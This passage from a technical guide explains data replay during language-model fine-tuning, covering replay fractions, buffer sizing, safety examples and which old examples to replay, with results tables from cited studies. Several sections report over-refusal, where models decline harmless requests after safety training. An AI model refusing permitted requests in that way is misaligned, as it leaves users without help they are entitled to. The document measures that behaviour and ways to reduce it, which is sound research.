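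Replay uses little text. In one run with *p* = 1%, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only 600,000 pretraining tokens. The team also limited the distinct pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A tiny supply was enough when the fine-tuning set was also small. With a large fine-tuning set, the same replay text was repeated so often that the model overfitted to it, and the pretraining loss on other text rose. Longer runs therefore need more distinct replay text, even at the same replay fraction.

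### Checking the rule against the fitted constants

The formula allows a direct test of the 1% rule. Only its middle term depends on *p*, and replay multiplies that term by (1 + *Bp*)<sup>−α</sup>. For DM Mathematics, *B* is 9,135 and α is 0.74. At *p* = 0.01 the multiplier is 92.35<sup>−0.74</sup>, or about 0.035, so roughly 4% of this part of the forgetting remains. For English Wikipedia, *B* is 287 and α is 0.53, so the multiplier is 3.87<sup>−0.53</sup>, or 0.49, and almost half of this part remains.

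The table gives the same calculation for five of the domains. Its last two columns show the total predicted rise in pretraining loss, including the constant *E*, for the smallest model and the largest fine-tuning set. The losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Fine-tuning text | Share left at 1% | Share left at 5% | Rise, no replay | Rise, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 4% | 1% | 1.82 | 0.12 |
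| GitHub code | 18% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Scientific preprints | 25% | 8% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Legal opinions | 37% | 13% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| English Wikipedia | 49% | 24% | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Across all 12 domains, 1% replay leaves a median of about 28% of the rise in loss on pretraining text. Replay removes the largest share in the domains where training without it raises the loss most. Training on mathematics questions without replay makes the average token of web text about a sixth as probable as before, and 1% replay prevents nearly all of that drop. Training on Wikipedia does little damage even without replay, because Wikipedia already resembles the pretraining text. With 1% replay, training on either domain raises the loss by almost the same amount.

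The 1% rule therefore correctly describes how much damage remains for these models. Some forgetting still occurs at 1%, and a higher fraction can reduce it further. For scientific preprints, going from 1% to 5% would lower the predicted rise from 0.22 to 0.11.

No replay fraction removes the constant *E*, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to raising the learning rate for fine-tuning. Pretraining ended with the rate lowered to a hundredth of its peak, which improves the loss. Fine-tuning then ran at a constant thirtieth of the peak, which undid part of the improvement. By this account, the loss would rise a little even if the model continued on nothing but pretraining text. In the largest model, with 30 million tokens of mathematics and 1% replay, the part that depends on *p* is about 0.005, so almost the whole predicted rise is *E*. A developer who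 sees a small rise in pretraining loss that more replay doesn't reduce should try a lower learning rate.

The formula's accuracy is good, but less impressive than its percentage errors suggest, because they are measured against the whole pretraining loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. The average error is 0.49%. When the team fitted the formula only to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million fine-tuning tokens, it predicted the pretraining losses of the larger runs to within 0.83%. On a loss of 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, which is more than training on Wikipedia raises the largest model's loss before *E* is added. The formula is accurate enough to rank domains and predict large increases in loss, but not to choose between mixing in 1% and 2% pretraining data.

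The experiments are also limited as evidence about alignment training because the fine-tuning data was ordinary text from each domain, with no conversations, refusals or preference data, and forgetting was measured only by pretraining loss. The models were small and had no post-training behaviours to lose.

### Longer runs need more replay

The largest fine-tuning set in those experiments had 30 million tokens. Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on a large new body of text, can use thousands of times as much. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

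They used compute-equivalent replay, so a higher fraction meant fewer new tokens. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the continued training. These are the losses after it:

| Replay fraction (share of each batch) | Pile, after German | German | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.51 |
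| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 2.21 | 2.51 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | not tested | not tested |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 2.16 | 2.54 |

With German text, 1% replay removed about half of the forgetting. But the loss on the Pile was still 0.66 above its starting point, so the average token of the old text was about half as probable as before. Increasing replay to 25% reduced the rise to 0.16. With the more similar English text, 5% replay was enough to reduce it to 0.06.

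The benchmark results are consistent with the losses. The average score on English tests was 33.95 before the German training, 29.20 after it without replay, and 32.48 with 25% replay. On a German version of HellaSwag, the models with and without replay scored nearly the same (31.04 and 31.23). The team repeated the English experiment with a 10-billion-parameter model, and 5% replay reduced the rise in Pile loss from 0.23 to 0.04. The paper also cites two developers that used much higher fractions. DeepSeek replayed 30% pretraining data while training DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens, and another group used 60% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens.

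Results from 2026 suggest that these larger fractions are still needed with larger models. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text. These are their results for Qwen3.5-9B on German. As in the earlier work, replay replaced new data. The last column is the fall in scores on a set of multiple-choice tests.

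| Replay fraction | German loss | Rise in general loss | Fall in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.793 | 0.419 | 0.108 |
| 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 0.039 |

A 17% share gave values in between, with a German loss of 1.796 and a rise of 0.035 in general loss. Tuning by loss alone can be misleading, because a 32% share prevented 95% of the rise in loss but only 64% of the fall in task scores (last two columns). Qwen's own pretraining data is not public, so the team replayed data from Nvidia's Nemotron models, and they suggest that the loss on this substitute text is a poorer guide to Qwen's abilities than the loss on its own data would be.

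The best share also varied from one setting to the next. When Nemotron-12B trained on legal text with 10% replay, its general loss still rose by 0.125. Thede and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require choosing a share in advance. During training, it measures which old text the model is forgetting and chooses each batch from a pool of that text and the new text. The replay share began near zero and reached 19% to 32% towards the end of training. Developers who use a constant share could reasonably include that range in their search when the run is long and the new text differs from the old.

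### Replay can improve the new task

So far, replay has seemed to protect against forgetting while reducing new learning, perhaps only slightly. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. They tested this in a setting where good data is scarce.

Their main experiments used models of 150 million parameters, a total training budget of 4 billion tokens, and only 4 million tokens of target data. The general text was C4, a filtered web collection. The target data was mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction following (Flan). The model first trained on C4 alone and then on the target data, with or without C4 mixed in. The replay fraction was the share of steps in this second stage that used C4. For each replay step added to the second stage, the researchers removed one from the first,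 so that replay got no advantage from extra computation.

To make the comparison fair, they also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data for the runs without replay, which could make as many as 64 passes before overfitting. They expressed each gain as data efficiency. An efficiency of 1.87 means fine-tuning without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss on held-out examples.

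| Target data | Gain from replay in fine-tuning | Gain from replay in mid-training | Gain from also moving target data into the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (instructions) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The mid-training columns come from a second set of experiments, in which one learning-rate schedule covered both stages and the optimizer kept its state between them. That change alone improved data efficiency by 2.77 to 9.92 times over ordinary fine-tuning, far more than replay did. People who fine-tune a released model usually can't make this change, because developers rarely publish checkpoints from before the final drop in learning rate.

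Bethune and colleagues found that the fraction hardly affects the new task, but they tested nothing above 5%. Kotha and Liang tested 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the two findings don't contradict each other. A developer who wants this benefit will probably have to try fractions well above the one needed to prevent forgetting.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more steps to recover. The extra steps could matter a great deal because a single batch held about as many tokens as the whole target set, so even 64 passes took only about 64 steps. The other possibility is that replay reduces overfitting to a small, noisy sample. Mixing in old data did this in a simple linear regression with 400 dimensions. A well-tuned penalty on the size of the weights worked even better there,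 but weight decay, the nearest equivalent for language models, helped very little in the real runs.

They then tried two cases with 8-billion-parameter models. The first was web navigation, for which they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a limited number of human demonstrations from the Weblinx dataset. They replayed general instruction data as a stand-in for Llama's earlier post-training data, and measured the replay fraction in documents. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and replay improved it by up to 4.5%. Replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset helped less than replaying general instructions, so extra training steps are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The 4.5% is the best result among the settings they tried, so a developer who picks one fraction in advance should expect a smaller gain.

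In the second case, they trained the base Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque and replayed SlimPajama, since Llama's own pretraining data is not public. Accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning rose by up to 2%, and a wide range of replay fractions helped. Accuracy also rose with 40 million Basque tokens. This is modest evidence from one test, but it agrees with the results from the small models.

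A large replay fraction adds a lot of compute in this situation, because pretraining is already over and the developer can't shorten it to offset the replay steps. A fraction of 75% makes fine-tuning four times as long. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable because fine-tuning usually takes little compute and the target data is the scarce resource. For continued pretraining on billions of tokens, the benefit may not justify the extra compute.

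### When the benefit disappears

Replay helped the new task most when the model had not seen the target data before fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang tested this by moving some of the target data into the first stage of training. Once they had moved 75% of it, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes made the loss worse. They advise expecting a gain when the target domain is rare in the pretraining data, such as Basque, which makes up 0.035% of a large web crawl.

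That advice is less useful for comparing domains than it appears. StarCoder was the rarest of the three kinds of target data, because C4's filters remove code, yet it gained the least from replay in fine-tuning and tolerated the least replay. Flan, which resembled C4 most, gained the most. The evidence about rarity comes from changing how much of the same data the model had already seen. It doesn't show that an unfamiliar domain will benefit more than a familiar one, so a developer still has to test each domain.

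Replay is also no substitute for including the target data in pretraining. The last column of the table shows how much more the models gained when some of that data came earlier. On a logarithmic scale, replay alone achieved less than half of the possible gain with Flan and about two thirds with FineMath. It matched the best schedule only with StarCoder.

The same pattern appears in a one-billion-parameter model trained on symbolic music, which looks very little like web text. If the model was pretrained on web text alone, 10% replay during fine-tuning improves its loss on held-out music. It still does clearly worse than a model that had a small share of the music data in its pretraining mix, even if that second model gets no replay. The gap remains when both models use 10% or 20% replay. More replay delays overfitting, but it doesn't replace exposure to the music during pretraining. Organizations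 that pretrain their own models can add their specialist data at that stage, while others can only adjust the fine-tuning mix.

### How to sweep the fraction

The best fraction depends on the model, the length of the run and the distance between old and new data, so the reliable way to set it is to try several. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Fix the unit and the budget.** Count the fraction in tokens that contribute to the loss. Decide whether replay adds steps to the run or replaces new data, and keep to that for every fraction.
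2. **Separate the data.** The replay text must not overlap with the text used to measure forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) has a clean example, in which the replay data comes from a part of the web collection that appears neither in pretraining nor in the evaluation set. Set aside held-out examples of the new task as well, along with tests of the old abilities and of alignment.
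3. **Run two controls.** A run with no replay shows how much there is to prevent. A short run on pretraining text alone, at the same learning rate, shows how much of the loss comes from the learning rate and will remain at any fraction.
4. **Choose widely spaced fractions.** For a small fine-tuning set, 0, 1%, 5% and 25% cover the range in which forgetting usually comes under control. Add 50% and 75% if the new data is scarce and replay might improve the new task. For continued pretraining on a different kind of text, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% are a better start.
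5. **Tune the learning rate at each fraction.** Marek and colleagues found that a high fine-tuning rate normally causes more forgetting, but that replay lets a model use one, and reach its target loss much sooner, while avoiding most of the damage. A sweep at a single low rate would miss that advantage. The Muon-AdamW experiments repeat the whole learning-rate search with replay fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%.
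6. **Start small.** Ibrahim and colleagues report that differences between replay fractions appear very early in training, so short runs can eliminate the poor ones. Small models help too. In the experiments of Bethune and colleagues, a fine-tuning run on 3 million tokens with the 334-million-parameter model took under 30 minutes on four GPUs, against up to seven hours on eight for the largest model.
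7. **Confirm at full length.** A pilot run on less data underestimates forgetting. By the fitted formula, ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies the part that depends on *p* by 2.8 for DM Mathematics and by 1.3 for Wikipedia. Run the best two fractions in full, with more than one random seed if the budget allows.

The best replay percentage depends on how much performance on the new task one is willing to give up to preserve performance on the old ones. In the German runs, going from 1% to 5% replay lowered the Pile loss by 0.26 with no visible increase in the German loss. Going to 10% lowered the Pile loss by another 0.11 and raised the German loss by 0.01. Going from 10% to 25% lowered the Pile loss by 0.13 and raised the German loss by 0.03, and going from 25% to 50% changed them by 0.09 and 0.06 in the same directions.

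A developer who weights both losses equally would choose 50%. One who weights the German loss three times as heavily would choose 25%, and one who weights it five times as heavily would choose 10%. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 25% because its average loss was close to that of 50% and the model saw more new text. In an alignment run, developers would need to compare task scores and safety test results instead of the two losses. The smallest fraction that keeps the old abilities at an acceptable level is usually the safest choice, since it leaves the most room for the new training.

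## How much earlier instruction and safety data to carry into the next stage

Post-training often continues after the first round of supervised fine-tuning. A developer may add a stage for code and then another for medical questions, and each can erase part of what the model learned earlier. The instruction and safety data from earlier stages is then the natural material to replay.

The developer can train on all the datasets at once. This avoids forgetting between stages because there is only one stage, but it requires all the old data and a full new run for every addition. Training on the datasets in sequence is much cheaper and causes the most forgetting. A compromise is to keep a buffer, a stored sample of earlier examples, and mix it into each later stage. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, write the training set for stage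 *i* as

$$D_i^{\,r} = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j<i} r D_j$$

where *D<sub>i</sub>* is the new dataset and *rD<sub>j</sub>* is a sample containing a share *r* of an earlier one. With *r* = 0 this is plain sequential training, and with *r* = 1 it is training on everything so far.

### What 1% meant for T0

Scialom and colleagues started from T0, a model trained on 50 datasets written as natural-language instructions. They taught it eight new tasks in sequence, including simplifying text, writing haiku, answering questions about COVID-19 from memory and writing tweets in the style of a given celebrity. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on T0's original tasks and on 12 other datasets that were in neither T0's training data nor the replay buffer.

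They first taught three of the tasks separately, with *r* at 0, 0.25% and 1%. Without replay, performance on the 12 unseen datasets collapsed, though the paper shows this only as curves, with no exact score. Performance was almost stable with 0.25% replay and stayed level with 1%. The model learned the new task equally well in all three cases.

These are the results of the full sequence at 1% for the version with 11 billion parameters. The rows use different metrics.

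| Test | Before | Just after learning the task | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0's 50 training datasets | 54.2 | – | 53.7 |
| 12 unseen datasets | 65.6 | – | 64.4 |
| Headlines with a required word | 35.9 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| Haiku | 31.6 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| COVID-19 questions | 46.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Explanations | 37.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The version with three billion parameters did nearly as well, and teaching it the tasks in reverse order made little difference.

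The 1% is a share of each old dataset, not of the training run. The team counted each dataset as 100,000 examples, so 1% is 1,000. If all 50 original datasets contributed that many, the first new task had 50,000 replayed examples beside 100,000 new ones, a replay fraction of 33%. Even the 0.25% setting would give 11%. For small datasets, the stored share was also much larger than 1%. The haiku training set had only 9,742 poems, which the team repeated to reach 100,000, so 1,000 stored examples could include about a tenth of them. The experiment shows that a small sample of every old dataset can preserve a model's skills, but it doesn't show that those skills would survive if replay made up only 1% of training.

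### Training order and a very small buffer

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, tested a setup closer to current post-training than T0, which was not a chat model and had mostly short-answer tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on 110,142 worked solutions to mathematics problems, 20,022 coding examples and 86,060 chat conversations. They evaluated the models on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench (conversations scored by GPT-4).

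| Training | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | HumanEval, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dataset for that test | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| Everything at once | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths together, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
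| The same, with a buffer during chat | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

Training on all the datasets at once preserved mathematics but weakened chat, and in the largest model it also lowered the HumanEval score by eight points. Combining the datasets improved results when there was little data but caused interference when there was a lot.

The buffer in the last row had 430 mathematics and 78 code examples, or 0.6% of the examples in the chat stage. It closed 56% of the GSM8K gap between the fourth and first rows in the 7B model, and 89% in the 33B model. The evidence for code is weaker, because the 7B model solved only four more HumanEval problems. Larger buffers, up to a quarter of the specialist data, improved mathematics and code but made chat worse.

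Such a small buffer may have been enough because the model had just trained on more than 100,000 specialist examples. It might be less effective for a skill the model learned several stages earlier.

Dong and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three datasets on the 7B model, without a buffer. The model generally did best on the subject it was trained on last. With chat last, MT-Bench was about 5.7 and GSM8K about 30. With mathematics last, GSM8K rose to 48 and MT-Bench fell to between 4.6 and 4.7. With code last, MT-Bench fell to about 3.7. It is therefore reasonable to train the most important behaviour in the final stage and replay data for the earlier skills there.

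### A buffer protects what it contains

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained five chat models on eight tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks included science questions, summaries of council meetings, German text simplification, Python code and arithmetic. The replay runs mixed in 10% of the data from earlier tasks, along with examples from LIMA, a small general instruction set.

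The table shows the average change in score on the earlier tasks since the model learned them, and accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the eight tasks.

| Model | Earlier tasks, no replay | Earlier tasks, replay | GSM8K before | GSM8K, no replay | GSM8K, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −8.3 | +2.6 | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −7.0 | +0.4 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
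| Vicuna 7B | −8.4 | +0.2 | 23.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Vicuna 13B | −5.9 | +0.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −15.4 | +1.1 | 33.2 | 4.3 | 8.2 |

Replay preserved the models' performance on all the tasks in the sequence but almost none of their mathematical ability, probably because the arithmetic datasets in TRACE give only final numbers, while GSM8K requires several steps of working. Replaying examples from those datasets gives the model more practice in skipping the steps. In a smaller experiment, the 7B Llama model scored 13.2 points higher on GSM8K when reasoning written by GPT-4 was added to the training answers than it did with replay.

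Replay did help with some abilities outside the sequence. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 13B Llama model scored 49.7 before training, 19.5 after training without replay and 36.5 with it. But a developer who tests only the replayed tasks would miss the remaining drop. The buffer needs examples of every ability worth keeping, in the form users need.

### Newer models still need replay

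Later work also finds that a small amount of replay greatly reduces forgetting but often doesn't eliminate it. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for three models trained on tasks in sequence with a replay budget of 1%. Scores on earlier tasks fell by 11 to 17 points without replay and by 3 to 5 points with ordinary replay. Replacing the stored responses with the model's own responses reduced the remaining drop by 42% to 46%.

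Replay also protected a recently learned reasoning skill in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026). The team had trained a model repeatedly on the same solutions to math problems, which left its new ability fragile and caused an extra loss of 13.1 points during a mild further stage of training. Drawing 6.25% of each batch from the model's earlier training texts reduced the extra loss to 1.1 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The team did not test replay in its harsher training stages.

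Weight averaging is also a strong alternative to replay here. *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models on four text-classification tasks in sequence, periodically averaging the current weights with those from the start of the task. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the paper compared this method with replay from a 500-example buffer, which supplied about 10% of the input tokens after the first task. All runs had the same total token budget.

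| Method | Final average accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 78.4% | 117.5 s |
| Replay | 78.8% | 133.0 s |
| Both | 79.8% | 130.7 s |

In a separate test that trained only a small set of weights added to the 14-billion-parameter model, averaging reached 79.9% accuracy and replay 78.6%. Replay-based methods could do better in smaller models. The differences are modest, and classification accuracy is weak evidence of how a model handles conversation or refusals, but the combination is worth including in a comparison.

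### Carrying safety examples forward

In TRACE's safety test, GPT-4 rated most of the trained models' responses as equal to those of the original models, but the test covered only 178 hate-speech prompts. More recent work treats the loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning as an established problem. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which task training weakened a model's safety, but it also warns that too much safety data can cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests.

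Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured both effects. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. These were the results for LLaMA 7B:

- **No safety examples:** 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe.
- **100 examples (0.5% of the mix):** Harmfulness scores began to fall.
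- **500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%):** Responses became substantially less harmful. The paper charts average harmfulness scores but gives no matching count of unsafe responses.
- **2,000 examples (9.1%):** The model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

Standard benchmarks missed the over-refusal. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

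The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained on instructions. A safety buffer should therefore cover the different ways people phrase requests.

These were base models with no safety training to forget, so the experiment shows how many examples it takes to teach refusal. Preserving refusal in a model that already has it may take fewer. *GR-SAP* (2026) tests that case with synthetic safety data and finds that making it 10% of the training examples is enough to retain safety. The paper keeps the total number of examples constant, so the safety data replaces a tenth of the task data.

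A larger share of safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K with different amounts of safety data. A few examples from Aegis greatly reduced the success rate of harmful requests, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share increased. The suspected causes are noisy examples in BeaverTails and narrow coverage in the Aegis sample, so a developer who sees safety decline as the share grows should inspect the data before adding more. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

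### Limiting over-refusal

The number of refusals matters less than the other data mixed with them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased their harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them. They left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more helpful examples, including crisis conversations. Their checks during development used only 16 safety prompts and 34 over-refusal prompts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

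Harmless requests that look suspicious are especially useful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on safety prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks. The ranges cover two ways of choosing the safety prompts.

| Outcome | 8B, safety only | 8B, mixed | 3B, safety only | 3B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
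| Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% |
| Refusals of harmless, attack-like prompts | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refusals of plain harmless prompts | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |

The mix prevented many needless refusals but let a few more attacks succeed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the application. After mixing, the models still refused a large share of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

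Adding harmless examples that closely resemble the requests a model should refuse can reduce needless refusals with little loss of correct ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested this on models that should refuse certain political requests. The rate of needless refusals near the boundary between the two kinds of request fell by 0.48 for a Qwen model and 0.53 for an R1 model, while the rate of correct refusals fell by only 0.03 and 0.04. Results on XSTest, a general test of over-refusal, changed little, so pairs on one topic can't be expected to correct over-refusal elsewhere.

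Developers can also change the wording of the safety responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that, in tests with 256 to 2,048 safety examples, models trained only on the reasons for declining made fewer false refusals than models whose examples included an explicit refusal statement.

Equal numbers of safety examples and examples against over-refusal are a reasonable starting point. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) searched over different mixes and ended at 1,200 of each. Those counts suit one model and one pair of datasets, so they are only a first guess for other developers.

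### Setting buffer size and replay fraction together

A replay fraction determines how often the model sees old examples, but not how many different ones it sees. Let *S* be the number of steps, *b* the batch size, *p* the replay fraction in examples and *M* the number of examples in the buffer. The average number of times the model sees each stored example is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{S\,b\,p}{M}$$

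A run of 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 processes 1,280,000 examples. At 5% replay, 64,000 of those come from the buffer, so the model trains on each example in a 1,000-example buffer 64 times. If the new dataset has 400,000 examples, the model trains on each of those only about three times.

| Replay fraction | Replay draws | Passes, buffer of 1,000 | Passes, buffer of 10,000 | Passes, buffer of 50,000 |
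|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,800 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 64,000 | 64 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 128,000 | 128 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 320,000 | 320 | 32 | 6.4 |

Raising the replay fraction when the buffer is small mostly repeats the same examples, which can lead to the overfitting described earlier. A low fraction leaves much of a large buffer unused. At 1% replay with 50,000 stored examples, the model never sees about three quarters of them during the run.

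The same 1,000 examples can be plenty for a short run. Scialom and colleagues and Dong and colleagues added the buffer of *M* stored examples to the *N* new ones. The replay fraction is then *M*/(*M* + *N*), and the model sees each stored example as often as each new one. With 20,000 new examples and a buffer of 1,000, the fraction is 4.8%, and the model sees each stored example three times in three passes over the combined data.

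For a longer run, the developer can choose a replay fraction and a maximum number of passes, then calculate the buffer size. At 5% replay and no more than four passes, the run above needs 16,000 stored examples. If only 1,000 exist, four passes provide 4,000 draws, or 0.3% of the run. To reach 5%, the developer must find more examples, accept more repetition or shorten the run. Four passes is only an example of a cautious limit, since the experiments above don't establish a safe number.

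Storing several responses to each prompt may also help. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, giving the model a new correct solution each time it returned to a problem prevented the later damage in every stage where it was tried. It required eight correct solutions per problem instead of one. The method was tested when the model first learned the skill, not during replay, but it would also reduce repetition in a replay buffer. With eight responses per prompt, 64 passes over 1,000 prompts would show each response only eight times.

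The developer should do the calculation separately for each type of data. If 2% of a general buffer consists of refusals, 5% replay gives the model 1,280 refusals, or 0.1% of all examples in the run. To make refusals 1% of the run and matching harmless requests another 1%, the developer needs 12,800 draws of each. With a limit of four passes, the developer has to store 3,200 of each.

The number of earlier stages also matters. A buffer of 1,000 examples divided equally among eight earlier datasets holds only 125 from each. Adding 1,000 examples for every dataset, as Scialom and colleagues did, preserves coverage of each one. But if total replay stays at 5% of the run, each dataset still makes up only about 0.6% of it.

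A useful pilot varies both the replay fraction and the buffer size, for example by testing 1%, 5% and 10% replay with a small and a large buffer. If more replay helps only with the large buffer, the small buffer has too few distinct examples. If buffer size makes no difference but a higher fraction helps, the model needs more replay.

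## Choosing which examples to replay

Once a developer has set the replay fraction and the buffer size, they still need a rule for picking the old examples in each batch. The simplest rule is to draw them uniformly at random. Researchers have proposed many cleverer rules, but several did no better than uniform sampling.

### Why random sampling is hard to beat

The average gradient over a random sample equals, in expectation, the gradient over the whole pool. Random replay therefore optimizes that pool's loss with some added noise, while other selection rules give some examples extra weight. Random sampling also takes almost no compute, because it doesn't run the model to score candidates. And it covers abilities that nobody thought to test, whereas a scoring rule may never replay examples that get low scores. If chess notation makes up 0.1% of a pool, a random draw of 1,000 examples has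 a 63% chance of including some, and a draw of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

When old data arrives as a stream too long to store, reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies, one in reinforcement learning and one with language models, that compared reservoir sampling with storing the most surprising examples. Surprise-based storage did poorly in both.

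Random replay is wasteful because it mostly picks examples the model still remembers. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports that only 1% to 10% of the examples in its pool of old tasks were forgotten. The other rules try to identify in advance which examples the model will forget.

### Four candidates and three rules

Suppose a model is partway through training on customer-service conversations, and the next batch has room for two replay examples. The table gives invented values for the average loss per token on four candidates. The trial update is one gradient step on the new conversations in the next batch.

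| Candidate | Pretrained model | Now | After a trial update | Rise since pretraining | Rise from the trial update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled product listing | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| French–English translation | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Worked arithmetic problem | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| News article | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.49 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

- **Random selection** picks each of the six possible pairs with equal probability. Five of the six include the translation or the arithmetic problem, the two examples the model has partly forgotten, but only one includes both.
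- **Highest-loss selection** picks the product listing and the news article, neither of which the model has forgotten. The listing has a high loss because nobody could predict its product codes, and training on it again would mostly teach the model to memorise them.
- **Largest-increase selection** picks the translation and the arithmetic problem.

If there is room to replay only one example, choosing the one whose loss increases most depends on where the increase is measured from. The translation's loss has risen most since pretraining, but the next update would raise the arithmetic problem's loss more.

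In alignment training, largest-increase selection can replay text that the training is meant to suppress. If the pool contains a page of abusive replies, successful training should raise the loss on that page, and the rule would then prioritize it for replay. Developers should remove text that they want the model to stop producing before applying the rule.

### High loss as the signal

Hazard and colleagues nevertheless argue for storing surprising examples. Before the model trains on a new dataset, their program computes each example's average loss and stores the examples with the highest values. The buffer holds 2% of all the data, split equally among tasks, and later batches draw from it at random. Selecting the examples requires one forward pass over each new dataset.

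They reason that a model has already learned most old examples well, so these contribute little to the gradient, and a small set of high-loss examples approximates the gradient of the old tasks better. They report that the rule beat random replay on sequences of up to 15 tasks, most of them text classification. Their largest gain, up to five points of accuracy over earlier methods, also relied on a running average of the weights, so the choice of examples explains only part of that gain.

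The type of data may help explain the conflict with the earlier studies. A high loss often indicates a hard example in a clean labelled dataset, but in web text it is more likely to indicate noise, like the product listing. Hazard and colleagues describe a partial remedy from Sun and colleagues (2022), who also discard examples whose labels the model still predicts badly after an update.

### Testing a trial update

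Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, look for examples that the next update would damage. In their image-classification experiments, each step went as follows:

1. Take a trial gradient step on an incoming batch of 10 images and keep the resulting weights separate.
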